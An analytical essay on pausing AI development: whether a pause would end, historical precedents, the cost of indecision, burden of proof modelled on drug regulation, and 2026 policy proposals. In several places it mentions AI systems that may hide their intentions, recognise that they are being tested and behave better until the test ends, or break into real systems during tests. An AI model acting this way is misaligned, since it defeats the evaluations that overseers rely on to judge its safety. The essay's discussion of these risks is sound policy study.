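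These results mostly concern how one model behaves in new situations. For a pause to help, lessons also have to carry over from one model to a much stronger one. The UK institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but also that these models said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes nobody is testing it.

Researchers could use a pause well, but they would want to test their findings on a stronger system before relying on them. That test would be safer after a small step than after a 500-fold jump. PauseAI would approve certain training runs during the pause if people can assure their safety. If they can't, and alignment research makes too little progress, PauseAI would fall back on trying to make humans more intelligent.

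Carlsmith would require approval at every new level of capability, so that no single decision ends the pause. Within one country, an independent agency could examine each company's evidence, as regulators already do for aircraft. This is much harder between rival powers. American developers might have to show their methods to inspectors who could pass them on to China, and any secret project could then use them. The countries taking part in a pause might therefore be unable to agree on how to resume development.

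### Why a temporary ban might last

Matthew Barnett, the critic of the astronomical waste argument, warned in 2023 that a pause could easily become indefinite. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. This estimate includes bans that would eventually end, so it isn't the chance of giving up advanced AI permanently.

Barnett expected people to extend a temporary ban because nobody can prove that an AI is safe. The main worry is that a system might hide its intentions even under close examination. He doubted that companies required to prove safety before resuming could do so within decades, or perhaps even centuries. Overhang would give people who feared a sudden jump at the end of the ban another reason to keep it. In the American survey of October 2025, most respondents wanted either proof of safety first or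 no superhuman AI at all, which suggests that he was right about what the public would demand.

PauseAI accepts that AI could become taboo, and that humanity might then lose AI's benefits and face other dangers without its help. To prevent this, it proposes stating in advance that development should resume once people can build "provably safe" AI. But a clear condition doesn't end a pause if nobody can meet it, and Barnett argues that nobody can meet this one. In the same article, PauseAI also asks for something weaker, a good enough consensus that people know how to build aligned AI and have the institutions to do it carefully. The choice between these standards could change the length of a pause by decades.

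Formal proof has become much easier since Barnett wrote. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. A programmer can state exactly what such a proof has to establish, for example that a program never crashes with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size, but nobody knows how to state with the same exactness that an AI will not try to take power.

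Carlsmith thinks that very high absolute standards could be a mistake even in a perfectly coordinated world, because other dangers continue during the wait. In Binder's model, for example, research never brings the risk to zero, so people who insisted on zero would wait until something else killed them.

A pause could also fail to end even if nobody sets an impossible standard. Bostrom's calculations of the best launch date assume that people keep to it, but they might put it off each time it arrives. Suppose that research has stopped making AI safer, that a launch carries a 2% risk of killing everyone, and that 0.8% of people die during each year of delay because cures come too late. Waiting then achieves nothing. But if the officials in charge give only half weight to harm that comes after the current year, they count launching this year as a loss of 2 and launching next year as half of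 2.8, or 1.4, so they wait. A year later they do the same sum and wait again. They could go on like this forever, even though they always sincerely intend to launch within a year.

The opposite bias is also possible. A leader who wanted credit for curing cancer before an election might give too much weight to the benefits and launch too early. Procrastination is more likely if the public would blame officials for a disaster but not for the deaths a launch could have prevented.

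### Would the money and the interest return?

Lost investment is why wolajacy expects a pause to become permanent. In this view, AI progress looks exponential only because people keep investing more. Investment depends on momentum, borrowing costs and market mood, and a pause would end the momentum. That would probably lead to an AI winter, a long slump in which only the gradual improvement of chips continued. Kaplan attributes more of the recent progress to better methods, but the two accounts are compatible because investment also pays for the researchers and experiments behind those methods.

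The search for historical overhangs led to a similar conclusion. Investors leave quickly when a ban makes a field look unpromising, but they can also return quickly. Talent recovers more slowly, because students choose other careers and take years to replace. A pause would also give chip makers less reason to improve their products, since AI companies are among their largest customers.

A slump is still far from a permanent end to AI development. If the price of computing power kept halving every two and a half years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $60 million in ten years and $4 million in twenty, even without better methods. People could then restart AI development without a boom. Prices would probably fall more slowly if AI companies stopped buying chips, but prices would have to stop falling altogether to keep AI development unaffordable without a boom. Even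 then, a government could pay for it.

If wolajacy is right about investment, overhang is a smaller worry, because companies without money or experienced researchers couldn't make the sudden jump that Belrose feared. A burst of progress is most likely after a short ban that everyone expects to end, since companies have reason to keep their chips and staff, while a slump is more likely after a long ban with no end in sight. A critic who uses both arguments against the same pause should explain how it could cause both.

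Grace thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters say. Grace compares worrying about a very long halt to being on fire and not wanting anyone to put out the flames, in case you can never get warm again. Grace thinks the worry makes sense only if people today are far more capable of acting than people in the future will be.

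But people can remember a technology and still forbid it. Many countries have for decades banned human cloning, one of Grace's examples of restraint. One can reply that powerful AI would be worth far more than cloning to whoever built it.

Barnett gives a good reason to think this difference matters. Governments have repeatedly tried and failed to get rid of tax havens, because a country can gain so much by becoming one. A country that broke a ban on AI could gain far more. Barnett therefore thinks an indefinite ban could plausibly last more than a few decades only with something like a global police state. This is a serious argument against attempting one, but it also supports Grace. If a ban is that hard to maintain, it is unlikely to become permanent merely because nobody got round to lifting it.

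### Three earlier pauses

**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked scientists to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The committee feared that these experiments might create dangerous new microbes. The request had no legal force, but scientists largely followed it. The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it in February 1975 with guidelines that ruled out some experiments and set precautions for others. Regulators have since relaxed some of these rules, but the rules are still stricter than they were before the pause.

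Gain-of-function research gives microbes new or stronger abilities. In October 2014 the American government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Advisers reviewed the risks, and officials exempted some projects. The National Institutes of Health lifted the pause in December 2017, when the government had a new procedure for reviewing such proposals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

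**German nuclear power.** After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, Angela Merkel's government shut Germany's oldest reactors for what it said would be three months, but they never reopened. By the end of June, parliament had voted to close all the others by 2022. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused an energy crisis, the government delayed closing the last three until April 2023.

Barnett uses Germany's three-month nuclear pause after Fukushima as an example of a temporary pause that became permanent. But Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel's government had postponed the phase-out only months before the accident. The pause gave politicians an occasion to return to a policy that many voters had wanted for decades. The pause became permanent because parliament chose to make it so, not because officials kept putting off a decision.

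In the two biological cases, the people who stopped the research mostly wanted it to continue under better rules, and they assigned someone to write those rules. In Germany, the strongest supporters of the pause wanted nuclear power to end. An AI pause could attract both kinds of supporter. Some would want time for alignment research, while others would want to protect jobs or to keep powerful AI from ever existing. Which group had more influence when the pause came up for review might matter more than what the people who started it intended.

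None of the three cases is very close to AI. Recombinant DNA was a young field without a large industry, and scientists could test many of their fears in contained experiments. AI companies have far more money at stake, which would increase the pressure to resume, but researchers can't test a superintelligence as safely as a weakened bacterium. The gain-of-function pause covered only American government money, so research could continue elsewhere. Germany could replace nuclear power with coal, gas, wind and solar power, but powerful AI may have no substitute. On the other hand, Germans gave up something they already had, and voters might find it easier to go without cures that nobody has yet seen.

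We can also learn little from the cases about a pause that has to hold between rival powers. Germany didn't need anyone else's permission to close its reactors or to reopen them, and the American government could restore its own funding at any time. Under a treaty, one country might be ready to resume years before another, and it would then have to persuade the other, wait or break the agreement.

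The terms of a pause could make it easier to end. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* points out that when a ban is due to expire, the coalition that won it usually still exists, while the industry it restricts has probably lost money and influence. An expiry date means that supporters have to win a new political fight to renew the ban, rather than opponents having to win one to repeal it. Carlsmith suggests expiry clauses to keep international institutions from becoming entrenched.

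PauseAI objects to a pause with a fixed length, because it could end before anyone knows how to build AI safely. Irving's plan for a single company also sets no end date. The company resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause, though it would have to judge their intentions from ambiguous evidence. For a pause by governments, a renewable term of two or three years might be a reasonable compromise. Legislators could still renew it out of habit or let it lapse too soon, but companies and researchers would know when the next decision was due and could prepare evidence for it.

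## What does it cost not to decide?

If legislators do nothing, a pause with an expiry date ends, while a pause without one continues. The harm from failing to decide therefore depends on the *fallback*, meaning what the rules allow until somebody decides. This matters directly for the default claim, which is that people get a world without powerful AI if nobody decides anything.

### The fallback today

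As of December 2026, American companies can go on training stronger models if the government does nothing, and few of those who could stop them want to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among American developers that AI may soon need a slowdown, but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. In September President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. Kyle Saunders's *AIPolitics 29* (2026) reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium and left safety to the companies.

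AI companies don't have complete freedom. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of another. But these measures restricted access to finished models, and a company that can't sell a model may still be able to use it to build the next one.

A new law would need wide agreement. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Parekh 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0*), but any AI law will have to survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation (Londono 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. If it falls short, the present fallback stays in force.

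AI now advances further during each month of indecision than it used to. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. A government that takes as long to decide as it would have two years ago therefore sees about twice as much progress on those tasks before it decides.

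### The price of one month

Suppose that building goes on while a government deliberates. Gan uses a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months at full speed. Spread evenly, that is about 4.2 percentage points a month. The catastrophe in this scenario is a permanent loss of human control, but if we count it as the death of all 8.2 billion people, a month of indecision costs an average of

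$$\frac{0.75}{18}\times 8.2\ \text{billion} \approx 340\ \text{million lives}.$$

If the risk over those 18 months were 1%, the same sum would give 4.6 million.

Now suppose that building has to wait for approval. A month of indecision then delays powerful AI by a month. About 5.2 million people die in an ordinary month, so the delay could lead to roughly that many deaths at most. Someone who believes the 75% figure should expect indecision to lead to about 66 times as many deaths if building continues as if it waits. At 1%, the two death tolls are nearly equal.

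This comparison is too simple, because stopping for a month doesn't remove a month's share of the risk. Much of the danger is step risk, which will remain when building resumes unless somebody has made the step safer. A halt removes a month of state risk only if people stop using the dangerous models, which they don't do in Gan's pauses.

The figure of 5.2 million deaths from a month's delay also needs correcting, because waiting causes those deaths only if AI would have prevented them. An AI that destroys humanity saves nobody, so if the chance of catastrophe is 75%, the expected loss is at most a quarter of that figure, or 1.3 million lives.

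The table leaves out state risk and values a month by how much risk an extra month of safety research would remove. It uses the two rates from earlier, with research removing 64% or 10% of the remaining risk each year, and counts only people alive now.

| Chance of catastrophe | Saved by a month of fast research | Saved by a month of slow research | Lost to a month's delay, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
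| 75% | 500 million | 54 million | 1.3 million |
| 1% | 6.7 million | 0.7 million | 5.1 million |

If the risk is 75%, waiting is better even if research removes only 1% of the risk a year. If the risk is 1%, waiting can still be the better fallback, but only if research removes more than about 54% of the risk a year, or if cures from AI would have saved far fewer people than the table assumes.

Three-quarters of the risk in Gan's scenario comes in the last three of its 18 months, at about 19 percentage points a month, compared with little more than one point a month before that. If a law takes a year to pass and another to take effect, legislators have to start before the 18 months begin, even though an idle month early on may look nearly harmless.

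### Too early to know, too late to control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to control, but nobody knows its effects well enough to say what needs controlling. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

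Leaded petrol shows how putting off a decision can make it harder to act later. In 1924 several workers died of poisoning at American plants that made the lead additive. The manufacturer stopped selling leaded petrol in May 1925 while an official committee investigated. The committee, which had about seven months, found no good grounds for a ban but wanted researchers to keep studying the long-term effects. Sales resumed in 1926. By the time scientists showed, decades later, that even low levels of lead harm children's brains, car makers had designed engines for leaded fuel and refineries depended on the additive. The United States began phasing out lead in petrol for cars in the 1970s and finished in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol, stopped in 2021.

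AI is now far along the same path. When Irving and Askell wrote about a safe default in 2019, holding back would have meant giving up fairly little, but there was little evidence about what powerful systems would do. There is now much more evidence, including cases of models breaking into real systems during tests, but there is also much more to lose by stopping. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public in a record-breaking debut (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026), so its shareholders now have a stake in the pace of AI.

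The dilemma could be worse for AI than it was for lead. Governments took decades to ban leaded petrol, but they could still ban it after the damage was clear. With AI, the first conclusive evidence of danger might be a system that nobody can control. In that case, people would not know enough to act until it was too late.

This doesn't show that governments should stop a technology early. At that stage they don't know whether it is harmful, and many new technologies that frightened people turned out to be fine. Rules also become entrenched as officials and companies adapt to them. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct if they prove wrong. This advice favours pausing over launching a system that nobody could recall, and a pause with regular reviews over a permanent ban.

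### Half-measures

A government that can't agree on whether to stop AI may settle for slowing some part of it, but the easiest part to slow may not be the dangerous one. If a rule only delays public release, customers wait for a useful model while the company keeps using it to develop a stronger one. Such a rule could reduce misuse by the public but would do little about loss of control inside the company.

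The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres but let them keep training models in the ones they have. As chips became scarcer, companies might serve fewer customers to protect their research. In the long run the bill would probably slow the research too, since it needs computing power. Whether the slowdown made anyone safer would depend on safety research, because in Gan's model, limiting research on stronger models raises the risk if safety research achieves nothing.

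Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days avoids this fault, because it restricts a company's use of a new model in its own research but still lets the company sell it. Its weakness is that research would continue with the previous model, which is usually only slightly behind. Häggström, in criticising the plan, supposes that six more generations of models stand between now and superintelligence. Six waits of 60 days would then add up to a delay of almost a year only if all research stopped during each one. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to produce the estimate in their title, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. For a 14-day wait, they estimated a delay of 37 days.

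Besides adopting the 14-day version, Anthropic moved the main training run for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Because Anthropic's other research continues, Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. But the company could also move staff to security and monitoring, and Amodei said it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though outsiders can't easily tell how serious they were. A delay that barely postpones dangerous capabilities can therefore still be useful if people use it to do safety work they would otherwise have put off.

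### Who has to prove what?

If nobody can tell whether a system is safe, what happens to it depends on who has the *burden of proof*. Either critics have to prove that it is dangerous, or developers have to prove that it is safe.

American drug law has tried both approval and refusal as the default when regulators don't act. Under a 1938 law, a company's application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 the application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, went to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency. She found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. In late 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application a few months later. A busier or less stubborn official could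 have let thalidomide through by not responding in time. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so a drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it, and the company has to show that it is both safe and effective.

People also die under the newer arrangement, while an effective drug waits for approval. A regulator can err by approving a drug that doesn't work or by holding back one that does. A stricter test makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. The usual standard allows a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck.

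*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), by Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat, examines whether that standard is right for the deadliest diseases. It uses US figures on the death and disability each disease causes to compare the harm from a useless drug's side effects with the harm a disease does when an effective drug never reaches patients, then calculates which standard would do the least harm overall. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best standard would let a useless drug pass 23.9% to 27.8% of the time. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, that rate would be 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the usual rule.

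A simplified version shows why the answers differ so much. Suppose a drug is as likely as not to work. Its trial gives a score that averages 0 if it doesn't work and 3.24 if it does, with random variation of one point (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1). Let $k$ be how many times worse it is to reject a good drug than to approve a useless one. The regulator does the least harm by approving any drug that scores above

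$$1.62-\frac{\ln k}{3.24}.$$

| How bad is rejecting a good drug? | Useless drugs approved | Good drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A third as bad as approving a useless one | 2.5% | 10% |
| Equally bad | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 20 times as bad | 24% | 0.5% |

For a disease in the last row, the usual 2.5% standard would cause almost six times as much expected harm as the best standard. It would reject more of the ineffective drugs, but also one in ten effective drugs, when patients have few other treatments to try.

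If we apply the same formula to AI, the best standard depends on what happens after a rejection. Suppose that rejecting a safe system delays it by a year and causes at most 62 million deaths, while approving an unsafe one kills 8.2 billion people, making the wrongful rejection less than a hundredth as bad. The best standard would then approve fewer than one in a thousand unsafe systems and reject almost half of the safe ones. But if rejection is permanent and everyone alive today would otherwise have been cured, the two errors cause about the same number of deaths, and the best standard approves about 5% of unsafe systems. A very strict standard is therefore reasonable as long as developers can improve a rejected system and apply again.

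The formula also needs a test whose scores regulators can interpret, and AI regulators don't have one. In a drug trial, a few hundred volunteers take the risk, and doctors can learn from them what the drug will do to other people. The risk from testing an AI system that might escape and threaten everyone can't be limited to a small group. An AI system might also detect that it is being tested and behave better until the test is over, which a drug can't do.

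Drug errors are also easier to recover from. The FDA can withdraw a bad drug, and because it judges many drugs, its mistakes average out. It makes sense to accept a 24% chance of approving a useless cancer drug because patients can then try another one. If an AI kills everyone, no later decision can make up for the mistake. So the comparison with drugs supports making developers prove their case, but it gives no reason to think the proof would be as straightforward as a clinical trial.

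### What the proposals of 2026 would do by default

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much tougher bill, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Amodei outlined a law in November. David Sacks, who shaped the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, thinks the companies can slow down by themselves.

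| Proposal | What happens if nobody makes a further decision |
|---|---|
| Leave it to the companies | Building goes on |
| The employees' letter | Building goes on, but governments may have better tools for slowing it |
| Anthropic's own waiting period | The company uses each new model to improve its successors after 14 days |
| Amodei's proposed law | Companies do the same after 60 to 90 days |
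| The data centre moratorium | Companies build no new AI data centres until Congress expressly ends the ban, but training goes on in existing ones |
| The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced development stays paused until a new department has written rules, and superintelligence stays banned |

The open letter from frontier lab employees does not change the fallback. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz endorses it but points out that it asks people to prepare for coordination rather than change the pace now. Preparing is a sensible response to Collingridge's dilemma, because better tools would keep AI controllable for longer, but the tools won't slow anything until somebody uses them. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, also wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

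Amodei's law would work rather like the drug law of 1938. The waiting period would end automatically, and the company could then use its model. An agency could extend the wait, and the government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but officials would have to act in time and justify their actions. Companies would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, which would give officials evidence to act on. But if the evidence were unclear and the agency hesitated, building would continue. Amodei wants a defined procedure for blocking a model, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland supports the power to block, but doubts that officials can avoid contested judgments while the science of assessing risk is so poor. The more contested these judgments are, the more often models will go ahead because the waiting period has run out.

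The Act would reverse both what happens if no one decides and who bears the burden of proof. If the new department never agreed on rules, the pause would never end. Even after the pause, developers would have to submit their plans to the department before development and get its approval before deployment. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes the systems it allows will lead to medical breakthroughs.

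Those systems might be few. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill outlaws any system with even one "precursor" trait, including the ability to automate AI research, and that its sponsors have said today's models can do this. The bill would also ban possessing such a system or using it inside a company. On this reading, the bill's fallback is weaker AI than people have now. That would remove some state risk and postpone the next step, but people would lose tools they already use. The objection is a good reason to rewrite the bill's definitions, but hardly a reason to keep the present fallback. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI.

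The bill's poor prospects also show how hard it is to change a fallback. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that it was unlikely to pass in the Congress of the time. Until a bill passes, its strict fallback has no effect, and any delay, even by its supporters, lets building continue.

Amodei's plan also met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The worry is reasonable because a large company can afford assessments and inspectors more easily than a new rival can. Karpf, a critic from the other side, also doubts that the industry should police itself.

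According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), Sacks had earlier answered Amodei by asking why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. He is right that Anthropic can stop training without permission, but it can't make its competitors stop. An agreement among the companies to slow down might break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrict supply together. They may therefore need Washington's help to do it, and Kyle Saunders notes that they had asked for an antitrust bill.

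Drug regulators have found a partial remedy for slow decisions. Since 1992, companies have paid fees that fund the FDA's reviewers, and the agency has aimed to meet target dates, now usually about ten months for a standard application. If it misses the date, the drug stays off the market, but everyone can see that the agency is late. A ten-month review of powerful AI would result in at most about 52 million additional deaths, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance that everyone dies by more than about 0.6 percentage points. But companies now release new models every few months, so an agency would have to reserve such reviews for the largest advances or fall far behind.
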